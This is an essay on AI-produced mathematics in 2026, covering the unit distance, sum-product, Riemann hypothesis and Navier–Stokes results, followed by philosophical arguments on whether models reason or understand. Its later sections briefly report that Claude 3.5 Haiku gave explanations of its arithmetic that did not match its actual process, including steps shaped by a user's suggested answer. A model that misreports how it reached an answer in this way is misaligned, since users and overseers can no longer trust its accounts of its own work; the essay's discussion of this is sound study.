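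Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the hint an expert would need to find it. Suppose an expert can reconstruct a proof in time *t* after receiving a hint that is *k* bits long. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^*k* possible hints, so the difficulty of the proof is something like 2^*k* + *t*. A 10-bit hint would replace about a thousand guesses, and a 50-bit hint about 10¹⁵. For the unit distance problem, Gowers imagines hints such as looking for a counterexample, generalizing the known construction, and trying number systems of increasing degree. He suspects that the necessary hints are fairly short in total, and shorter than those needed for Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has measured the hints for either proof.

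Arul Shankar was more impressed and concluded that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". He doesn't dispute that the tools were known. The disagreement is mostly about how much credit to give for choosing the right tools and believing they would work. *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, an article from the Mathematical Association of America, credits the AI only with doubting Erdős and putting in the effort to try known approaches until one worked. But it adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

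Tao's post also makes the step look smaller. Someone used Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, to find a simpler construction that needs much less number theory. This construction increases both the degree and the number of primes, and its result lies between Erdős's and OpenAI's. Tao could easily imagine people or AI finding this version first, as a reasonably natural change to Erdős's grid, and then improving it to get OpenAI's result.

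Victor Wang thinks the model's chain of thought probably indicates that it used work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on these towers. Wood points out that the AI's paper didn't properly cite several closely related ideas. She would assume a human author hadn't known the earlier work, but a model is in some sense familiar with all of it.

However, the model didn't simply reproduce those papers. It used a weaker version of an argument that Hajir and his colleagues had published in a stronger form, which made its proof more complicated than necessary. It also used many primes once each, while Sawin noticed that a single prime used many times is enough. This looks more like applying a learned method than copying a text. The evidence is only indirect, because no outsider can search the model's training data or estimate the influence of these papers.

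Overall, the solution is clearly a new combination. Whether it is also a new method depends on what else people can do with it.

### Reuse within a week

One week later, mathematicians used the same idea to disprove the sum-product conjecture, another major one, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums of two numbers (allowing repeats like 3 + 3) but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2, from 1 to 512, have only 19 different products but 55 sums. According to the conjecture, a large set of *n* numbers can't have few of both, because either the sums or the products must number nearly *n*².

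Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed large sets of *n* numbers for which the number of distinct sums and the number of distinct products both stay below *n*^(2 − *c*), for a fixed *c* above 0. An older construction multiplied a run of consecutive numbers, which has few distinct sums, by a sequence of powers, which has few distinct products. But powers thin out so quickly that this reduced the counts very little. Number systems of high degree contain far more numbers that can replace the powers, which makes the reduction large enough to disprove the conjecture. The conjecture may still be true for ordinary whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

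The OpenAI result inspired Bloom and colleagues to try number systems of high degree. They asked GPT-5.5 Pro for feedback early on, and it suggested a short proof of one lemma, but they describe the main ideas as almost entirely human. People had taken an idea from an AI's proof and used it in a problem on a different subject. The idea had become a trick in the sense used here, and a paper by Pohoata proposed a name for it, "vertical amplification".

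People also improved the original result. The values that Alon and colleagues chose for their simplified proof gave an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and by July it had reached about 1.036.

The trick is now in the literature, so later models will presumably be trained on it. If one of them uses it to solve another problem, that solution will be traceable to "similar tricks" in its training data, even though a model introduced the trick to this part of mathematics.

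### What experts recognized in later proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Roman Sauer found a favorite trick of his own in two of the solutions. The trick replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. He wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the model used the trick, along with two papers that build on it, to solve problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

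This is an unusually good example of tracing an answer by its method, because the person who recognized the trick is the one who had been using it. It is also hard to fit into a debate that treats solutions as either drawn from training data or creative, because Sauer thinks these are both. He compares them to the work of mathematicians, who commonly rely on a few tricks applied with skill. He reacted within days of the release, so this is his first impression rather than a full study of the proofs.

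The most famous result in the release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals 0. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and according to the hypothesis they are all on the line in the middle, at ½. OpenAI's model proved that none lie to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, none lie to the left of 1/8, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. This limits how far the number of primes below *x* can be from its predicted value. For *x* = 10¹⁶, the error is at most roughly 10¹⁴, compared with roughly 10⁸ if the full hypothesis is true.

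Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report an early verdict, with a question mark, that there was "nothing much" original about the proof. The proof contains a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, but the AI's paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The result itself astonished experts. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. A startling result can evidently come from a much less surprising combination of methods.

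Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis in November, working with Claude. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 can have at most ten tenfold zeros. Nothing so convenient exists for whole numbers, where the equivalent would be something like differentiating them. Alpöge had started to combine two ideas, one of which was already new. These ideas led him and Claude to try a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be.

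This comes closest to a new method, because Stepanov's trick had seemed to have no counterpart for whole numbers. But a person and a model developed it together, so it doesn't clearly show what the model could do alone. We also have only Alpöge's account of who contributed what. The proof is long, and other mathematicians have barely begun to work through it.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

In the cases above, experts could at least search the published literature for the ideas, but in September 2026 a dispute began over whether an AI's solution had drawn on unpublished work. OpenAI had announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and predict infinite speeds. The model proved that they can if a specially designed outside force acts on the fluid.

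Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, he claimed OpenAI had tried to publish before him and suspected it had used his information without permission. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that he suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

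According to the same Hindustan Times article, OpenAI does say that it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of these seven famous problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The rumor contains no mathematics, but it is still a hint in Gowers' sense, because it makes spending millions of dollars on an attempt more reasonable.

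If the model's method does resemble Buckmaster's, the model could have arrived at it in at least three ways. Someone could have described the idea in the prompt. The model could have learned it from text that OpenAI added to its training data. Or it could have worked out the same idea independently from published papers, as mathematicians sometimes do. The finished proof could be identical in all three cases.

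To tell these apart, an investigator would need the prompts, the training data, and the dates when OpenAI collected it. Outsiders have none of this information, so they can't confirm Buckmaster's suspicion or OpenAI's denial. If the idea came through the prompt, even a perfect search of the training data would miss it. The October release has a similar gap, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, according to Leech and colleagues.

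In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof that the equations can also break down without an outside force. This result is stronger, but it doesn't help settle where the method in OpenAI's September proof came from.

### Counting the solved problems

Individual examples could mislead if people mostly talk about the most surprising ones. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

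The count also addresses a popular explanation of AI's success, that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples. When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He reasoned that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. In August, he still wrote that the most notable results by language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples (quoted in mjtsai, 2026, *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*).

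AI no longer appears to rely on counterexamples more than people do. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21%. Some results probably appear in both counts, so the two figures aren't independent.

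The share of counterexamples doesn't measure how original the results are. The unit distance counterexample took more ingenuity than many proofs, and a proof can be a routine application of a known technique. A problem's fame also doesn't show how hard it is or how much people learn from the solution. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude measure for similar reasons. But djbinder's count is hard to dismiss as a measure of reach, because people chose these problems long before the models existed and nobody could have put the answers into a training set.

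### Outside the literature

In 2025, Tao predicted that AI would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures in the literature and solve some high-profile ones, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. In March 2026, he told Patel that a gap between AI tools and mathematicians appears once the standard techniques run out. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him as saying that mathematicians value problems such as the Riemann hypothesis because they expect them to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

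The prediction was right, and if anything too cautious. The remark about the gap is now wrong if it means that models struggle with problems whose answers aren't in the literature. If it means that they struggle to solve problems using methods that aren't in the literature, it is still partly right, because experts who examine the solutions mostly recognize the techniques.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, drew a similar distinction in a conversation with Patel. Models know many fields deeply, so one would expect them to find the "lightning bolts" that connect two fields. Proving Fermat's last theorem also required mathematicians to build two large bodies of theory, one about elliptic curves and one about modular forms, before anyone could ask the question that connected them. Sanderson thought that building a new body of theory would take a different kind of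 skill from the one models had shown. None of the results described here clearly involves new theory on that scale, although the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may turn out to contain some.

Few human results do either, and many famous problems may not need it. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, used to think it unusual for a well-known problem to have a short, clever solution that everyone had missed, but he now suspects we are about to learn of quite a few more. People miss such solutions because they specialize and get attached to one approach or to a belief about the answer. A model that knows every field and works through an entire list of problems will find the ones that stayed open for these reasons.

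We could learn more about models' limits from the problems they fail to solve. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or about 9%. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model could not solve. If most of these were problems that experts expect to require new theory, that would support Tao's remark. If the failures were spread evenly across problem types, the model may just have needed more time, since it used the equivalent of only about three hours of ordinary computing per solution.

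The published results reveal even less about how the models found their solutions. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released an abridged chain of thought. Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and went quickly through a wide range of ideas. When it reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that starts with "Suppose optimistically that", it began to work through that idea methodically. The model may have searched broadly and happened to find something that worked, or it may have had a good sense of which ideas were promising. Gowers saw no obvious sign that it searched less efficiently than people do, but added that there might be a lot more thinking behind each written step.

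## Whether traceability or opacity counts against reasoning

Experts have recognized familiar techniques in most of the AI proofs they have examined, and nobody can explain step by step how the models found those proofs. Critics can use either fact to argue that the models didn't reason, or use both together to argue that no solution by a model could ever count as reasoning.

### The argument from origin

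1. The model's solution applies a method found in its training data.
2. Applying a borrowed method is not reasoning.
3. So the model did not reason.

Finding a solution's method in the training data counts against reasoning only if the model borrowed the method from there. A pupil can work out a rule that also appears in a book she has never opened, and a model could likewise work out a method that appears in its training data. To show that a model borrowed a method, researchers need causal evidence, such as the influence scores that link slope problems to pages with the slope formula. For most famous AI proofs, experts have only noticed a resemblance to existing work.

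Still, models probably borrow most of their methods, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise. If that premise is true, a pupil who solves 3*x* + 5 = 20 with the rule from her textbook isn't reasoning. Neither is a mathematician who uses proof by induction, which she almost certainly learned from somebody else.

An older version of the argument concerns programmers instead of training data. In 1842, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she knew about and hadn't proved anything about all possible machines.

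Lovelace's remark doesn't fit language models well, because their developers don't know how to order a program to disprove an Erdős conjecture. But Turing also considered the broader objection that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work wasn't "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known general principles.

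This reply is effective against the second premise because it applies the same standard to people. It doesn't show that machines reason, since a critic could also deny that people reason when they apply what they were taught, though few critics would want to go that far.

Knowing a fact doesn't mean immediately knowing all its consequences. Turing also pointed out that people tend to assume it does, which makes them undervalue the work of deriving those consequences, including work that uses borrowed methods. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has, in a sense, everything needed to find the best move in any position, but still can't find it. Similarly, the tools for disproving the unit distance conjecture had been in the literature for years before the disproof.

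### A few tricks

In *Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught* (1997), the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota recalled his annoyance when an older number theorist dismissed Paul Erdős's work because all of it could be "reduced" to a few tricks. Rota had carefully read some of David Hilbert's papers on invariant theory and found that the proofs of their deep theorems also reused a few tricks. He concluded that even the best mathematicians use a few tricks over and over.

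This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a proof that reuses a trick can't involve reasoning. It's weaker against the argument from origin, because Erdős and Hilbert may have invented their favorite tricks, and reusing one's own method is different from borrowing somebody else's.

Another of Rota's lessons does concern borrowing. He passed on the physicist Richard Feynman's advice on how to be a genius, which was to keep a dozen favorite problems in mind and test every new trick one hears or reads about on each of them. Most attempts fail, but once in a while a trick works, and people wonder how anyone could have thought of it. A model that tries everything it has learned on a list of 4,000 open problems does something similar on a much larger scale. Using tricks from elsewhere can't by itself disqualify the model's work as reasoning, because it would disqualify Feynman's method too.

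### Choosing, adapting and justifying

The critic's best reply is that people do more than apply methods. They choose a method because they see why it suits the problem, adapt it when it doesn't quite fit, and can justify the result. On this view, the second premise should be that applying a borrowed method is not reasoning unless one also does these things.

*Language and Thought*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that even a model that repeats a text from its training data must first select which text to produce, and that this is an extraordinarily difficult inference problem. But an ordinary search engine also selects relevant texts, by counting shared words, and shallow matching may be enough when a question closely resembles a page in the training data. The argument is more convincing when a problem and the method that solves it come from distant fields and share almost no vocabulary,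 as with the trick that Roman Sauer recognized in OpenAI's solutions.

Models have a mixed record of adapting. They have solved longer problems than any in their training data, but some have also subtracted small kiwis from a total when their size was irrelevant. The rejoinder assumes that people do clearly better. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this assumption on 142 people and 46 language models in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*.

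Their questions were short stories about everyday events, with two possible endings. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say where Chicago is now. It's still north of Ali, because turning around doesn't move it, and the same would be true of a painting. But people got 64% of such questions right when they were about distant things like cities and 58% when they were about nearby things like paintings. Models showed a similar pattern. Across all the questions, people averaged 71%, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%.

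In another story, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Most people (79%) correctly answered that the coffee gets colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% said the stew gets colder. I doubt this shows a failure of reasoning, because when a story mentions a stew and a stove, readers assume the stew is being heated. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention.

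Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause of the models' humanlike answers in their attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention. Some heads mattered more when "painting" became "mountain", which shouldn't affect the answer, and others mattered more when "north" became "south", which should. In the Gemma model that best matched people, switching off the heads sensitive to irrelevant content made the answers much less humanlike. Switching off the others had less effect.

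Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning, and that anyone who counts the resulting errors against models would have to say that people don't "really reason" either. However, the evidence about mechanism comes only from models, and the most accurate models were less like people. Studdiford and Lupyan also point out that people can step back and recognize their mistake. That is probably the best support for the critic's rejoinder, since this ability is part of what we mean by justifying an answer.

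Models can do some of this too. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), which is skeptical of their reasoning, cites a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless someone explicitly asked for criticism. This suggests that the models had some ability to check arguments but often didn't use it. Both models are several years old, and later models check their own work much more often.

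The rejoinder may be right about a particular model, but it changes the argument, which now depends on the claim that the model didn't choose, adapt or justify its method. Tracing the method to a textbook can't show that, because the pupil's rule comes from the same page whether she understands when to use it or applies it to every equation she sees.

### The argument from opacity

1. Nobody can explain the process by which the model reached its solution.
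2. A process that nobody can explain earns no credit as reasoning.
3. So the model's solution earns no credit as reasoning.

The first premise is true of the AI proofs that have made headlines. It's partly false for small tasks, since researchers can explain a good deal about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

The second premise can mean either that we shouldn't yet call the process reasoning or that the process isn't reasoning. Suppose a student hands in correct answers without working. A teacher may reasonably refuse to give marks for method, but she can't conclude that the student guessed. The first reading is sensible, but it supports only the conclusion that we don't know whether the model reasoned.

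On the stronger reading, an unexplained process can't be reasoning. This oddly implies that the networks that multiply modulo a prime number became candidates for reasoning only when somebody explained them, although nothing inside them had changed.

If a process had to be traceable to count as reasoning, people wouldn't qualify either, because nobody can trace how the activity of a mathematician's neurons leads to a proof. We can ask the mathematician, but people's reports about their own thinking are less reliable than they seem.

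### What people know about their own thinking

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Sometimes people don't notice something that influences them, and sometimes they notice it but don't realize it affected them.

In their best-known example, shoppers judged the quality of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. Jeremy Dean recounts in *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* that none of them mentioned the stockings' position when asked for their reasons. According to *The limits of introspection*, another account of the study, they happily justified their choices by qualities of the fabric.

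This resembles Haiku's claim that it carried the 1. Both explanations describe how someone might sensibly have reached the answer, but they're wrong about what happened. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), a later paper on "choice blindness", describes people who didn't notice that they had received something other than what they had chosen, and who then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

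Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much such results show. According to *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in 1984 as a rich source of data that researchers can combine with other data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that skeptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. This is plausible, since a shopper may be right that the fabric felt smooth to her even if she is wrong that this made her choose it.

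The way shoppers explain a choice between identical stockings is weak evidence about mathematicians, because the shoppers have no good reason to give. A person who writes out a long calculation, using each line to get the next, probably has a much better idea of how she reached the answer. Even so, she usually can't tell us why a useful idea occurred to her when it did.

The critic can accept all of this and reply that credit for reasoning depends on justification. A mathematician may not know where her proof came from, but she can defend every line and answer objections. The shoppers couldn't defend their choices, because the stockings were identical.

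That is a good reply, but it requires giving up the second premise. If an unexplained process can get credit because its result can be justified, then a model's process must be able to get credit in the same way. A model can provide a proof, and a proof assistant can confirm that every step follows. Many models can also answer questions about why a step is necessary.

The critic can still object that the model's justification may have had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. In Haiku's cosine calculation, for example, the user's suggested answer determined the written steps, so Haiku deserves no credit for calculating. We know this because researchers partly explained the process, so the example counts against treating opacity itself as the problem.

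### The dilemma

A critic can combine the two arguments:

1. Either someone can explain how the model reached its solution, or nobody can.
2. If someone can explain it, the solution turns out to be a trick, and using a trick is not reasoning.
3. If nobody can explain it, the process is opaque, and an opaque process is not reasoning.
4. So no solution by a model is reasoning.

The first premise is safe, except that explanations can be partial. The second depends on what "trick" means. The third is the strong version of the argument from opacity and has the same problems.

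If a trick is a method borrowed from the training data, the second premise is false. The dilemma does not cover the tiny network that adds modulo 113, whose method has been explained but was not borrowed from the training data.

| | Borrowed method | Method not borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can explain the computation | A pocket calculator that follows a rule its engineers built in | The network that adds modulo 113 |
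| Nobody can explain it yet | A language model that uses a known theorem in a new proof | A language model that invents a technique |

The two alternatives also overlap in the bottom left case, where experts may recognize every tool in a proof and still not know how the model came to use them.

If a trick is instead any process that works by ordinary mechanical steps, the second premise is true of every computer program by definition, and probably of brains too. Nothing could then qualify as reasoning, because a process would be too mysterious to count until people explained it, and a trick once they had. No discovery about a model could change that verdict, so the argument depends only on how the critic uses the word "reasoning", not on what models do.

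Turing observed in 1950 that when people claimed a machine couldn't do something, describing a method it could use made little impression on them, because they thought any such method was bound to be "really rather base". He also compared the mind to an onion. When we find a mental operation that we can explain mechanically, we decide that it isn't the real mind and peel it off like a skin, but then we find another skin underneath. Turing wondered whether we would eventually reach the real mind or a skin with nothing inside it. He admitted that this wasn't a convincing argument, and it isn't, since there might be something in the middle. But it does show why being able to explain an operation is a bad reason to conclude that it isn't thinking.

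Tao hedged his either-or claim with "may", which leaves room for solutions of other kinds. He goes further in his next sentence, where he infers that the means "would not qualify" as the result of true intelligence. If the means only may have these features, it follows only that they may not qualify.

Tao's comparison with a magic trick has a similar weakness. An audience is disappointed to learn how a magician sawed a woman in half because they discover that he didn't. But a correct proof is still correct after we learn how someone found it. Tao allows for this when he mentions technical respect.

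The case the dilemma leaves out doesn't prove that models reason, either. Few people would say the tiny network reasons about numbers, because it can't choose between methods, notice a mistake or do anything except add modulo 113. So a network can use an original, fully explained method without doing what most of us mean by reasoning.

### Block's lookup-table machine

If neither origin nor opacity settles the matter, one might look only at what a model can do. The philosopher Ned Block gives the classic argument against this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

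Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies all make sense, and store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

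If Block is right, whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers as well as on its behavior. A printed list of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would give exactly the same answers as the tiny network. No test of those answers could tell the two apart, even though only the network calculates them.

Nobody could build Block's machine. He quotes an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then unfold in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

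A language model that responds sensibly to almost any new paragraph, though, can't be looking up whole responses, because there are far more possible paragraphs than its training data could contain. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, strings of 100 tokens, and a pretraining dataset of 10¹³ tokens contains at most about 10¹³ of these strings. Most of the 10⁴⁷⁰ strings are gibberish, but even by Block's guess there are (10¹⁵)⁵ = 10⁷⁵ ways to put together five meaningful sentences.

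The model can still look up pieces, as Haiku does with 6 + 9. The numbers rule out one very simple mechanism, but they don't show whether the model combines the pieces by a general method or by a large collection of rules of thumb.

Block's argument also shows when a borrowed solution deserves no credit. He describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the two are in effect playing each other. His brilliant moves are no evidence of his own intelligence, and a memorized proof is likewise no evidence of intelligence in the model that recites it.

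But Block thinks that if people build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence belongs to it and not to them, just as ours is our own even though our parents did a lot to produce it. With the lookup machine, we can point to the programmer who thought of a particular joke. But when a model takes the slope formula from its training data and applies it to two points that appear nowhere in that data, no author thought of the answer.

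The lookup machine's origin isn't what makes it unintelligent, either. Block notes that it is logically possible for the machine's list to have come into existence without any programmers. It would then be no smarter, even though there would be nobody else to credit.

An unfamiliar mechanism doesn't disqualify a system either. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. So Haiku's strange way of adding isn't evidence against reasoning just because schools don't teach it.

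Philosophers have challenged Block's conclusion. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough behavioral test might suffice to detect intelligence. Block's account is also incomplete. He says the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, perhaps general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he can't say much more about what this richness is.

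### The taking condition

The standard example in Paul Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) is someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian asks what makes this an inference and not just one thought following another.

His answer is the taking condition: to infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) contrasts inference with the case of a depressive who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the man only associates the two and doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering.

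A thinker needn't do this consciously. Someone who has used a phone for a year unlocks it without thinking about the steps, but can recall them when something goes wrong. Boghossian thinks that taking can guide quick inferences in the same tacit way.

To meet this condition, a model would need an internal state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion and helps cause the conclusion. The word "so" in a chain of thought isn't enough, because a model's answer may not depend on the steps it writes. This was often the case for the small Qwen model that listed only algebraic operations. The answers of the version that wrote out every equation did depend on its steps, which is part of what Boghossian requires.

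The other part is harder to establish. Swapping Texas for California in Haiku showed that one internal state led to another, but the depressive's thoughts also lead to one another. To find taking, researchers would have to identify a state that tracks whether a conclusion follows, across many subjects, and show that suppressing it stops the model from drawing conclusions it otherwise would. The state should also respond to reasons, so that if someone points out that a step in an argument is invalid, the model gives up the conclusions that depended on that step and keeps the others. Nothing about a neural network obviously prevents it from having such a state.

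Boghossian excludes machines for a different reason. He is interested in inference that we can hold a thinker responsible for, and he says that with machines we hold the designers or users responsible instead. He also excludes animals, because he doubts that they could have done otherwise. This is a legitimate choice of subject, and he says that he is stipulating it. But it makes the question partly one about responsibility and control, which we can't answer just by searching the training data or mapping a circuit.

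Other philosophers think the taking condition is too strict. If inference requires me to take my premises to support my conclusion, and I reach that view by another inference, then that inference requires a further taking, and so on forever. Boghossian replies that the most basic takings come from intuition. Wright (2012) concludes that we should drop the condition. Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't explain all the knowledge we gain by inference and that we don't need it to understand what inference is, though he doesn't find it incoherent.

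Without it, a model can more easily count as reasoning. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that a basic inference requires only a built-in formal rule that operates on the structure of thoughts, regardless of their content. Cameron Buckner requires even less. He describes lions that rarely hunt giraffes but have learned to attack when a giraffe is stuck in a sandy riverbed and can't kick. In his view, a lioness who recognizes a new situation as one of this kind is making an inference, even though she follows no formal rule. Many language models would probably meet Buckner's standard, but the evidence on whether they have built-in formal rules is mixed.

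Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) compare these accounts in *How LLMs Might Think* and argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. They distinguish association from inference by what can change the transition from one thought to another. For example, someone who once got sick after eating a certain fish will feel nauseated by its smell even after learning that the cause was poison. Repeated experience without the bad result can break an association, as can rewards and punishments, but evidence can't. Inferences can also change in response to reasons.

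Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing a model. More pretraining works like repeated experience, since a model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after reading enough ordinary sentences. Fine-tuning with human ratings works like reward and punishment. Chatting looks like giving reasons, and they concede that it's the hardest case. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model will pair 4 with 9, which doesn't look much like association. But they think a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which don't change during a chat. On this view, a model can't come to believe what a user tells it, and a thinker can't act for a reason it doesn't believe.

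This puts too much weight on permanent storage. People with severe amnesia can't form new lasting memories, but they can follow a conversation and change their minds when someone gives them a good reason. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgments as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. A model could hold a passing judgment in its internal activity or in the text it has just written. When researchers changed an equation partway through the Qwen model's solution, it worked from the new equation, even though its weights hadn't changed.

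## What understanding requires beyond right answers

A clerk has to pick out the invoice numbers divisible by 9. A colleague has taught her to add up the digits and check whether the total is divisible by 9. For 4,563 she gets 4 + 5 + 6 + 3 = 18 and correctly concludes that it is divisible by 9. She has reasoned from a rule to a conclusion, but she doesn't know why the rule works.

The rule works because 10, 100 and 1,000 are each one more than a multiple of 9. So 4,563 is the sum of its digits plus 4 × 999 + 5 × 99 + 6 × 9, which is divisible by 9. Someone who sees this can also tell that the rule works for 3 but not for 7, and that in base 9 it would test for divisibility by 8. The clerk sorts the invoices perfectly but can't tell any of this.

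Understanding without reasoning is just as ordinary. A sleeping mechanic still understands engines, but she isn't reasoning about them. Reasoning is an activity, while understanding is closer to an ability that someone can have without using it. So even if we knew a model had reasoned its way to a proof, we wouldn't yet know whether it understood the proof.

Philosophers disagree about whether people must be able to put what they understand into words. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) allows for tacit understanding, such as a master craftsman's, which consists of habits of perception and response. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to giving reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates her view with people who can tell the sex of a chick without knowing how. They may well know the chick's sex, but it would be odd to say that someone understands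 the American Civil War but can't explain anything about it.

### Grasping how things connect

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. The clerk has two pieces of information, the rule and the fact that it works, but doesn't grasp the connection between them.

Stephen Grimm adds that the grasp has to be flexible. He compares it to a map of what depends on what, in which each item can take different values. Someone who understands the system can anticipate how changing one value will change the others. Only the digits can vary in the clerk's map, while the divisor and the base can also vary in the map of the person who sees why the rule works.

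Alison Hills argues that understanding requires an ability she calls "cognitive control". Suppose a friend tells you that it's right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. You could believe this on your friend's word and have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. To understand it, Hills says, you have to be able to work with the relationship, for example by explaining it or by drawing the right conclusion when the circumstances change. She thinks understanding is hard or impossible to pass on just by telling people things, because that is true of abilities in general.

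None of these accounts treats borrowing a method as evidence against understanding, but they differ on how much the method's origin matters. Kvanvig thinks it matters very little. He imagines a reader whose history book is full of errors about the Comanche, and whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. He thinks she could come to understand the subject through this luck, as long as her beliefs fit together and fit her evidence. By that standard, it makes no difference whether a model got a method from a textbook, a prompt or a lucky guess.

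Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues against Kvanvig that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can undermine it in the same way. On this view, where a solution came from matters, but borrowing it from a reliable source counts in favor of understanding because the solution isn't right by luck. Most people who understand algebra, for example, learned it from a good textbook.

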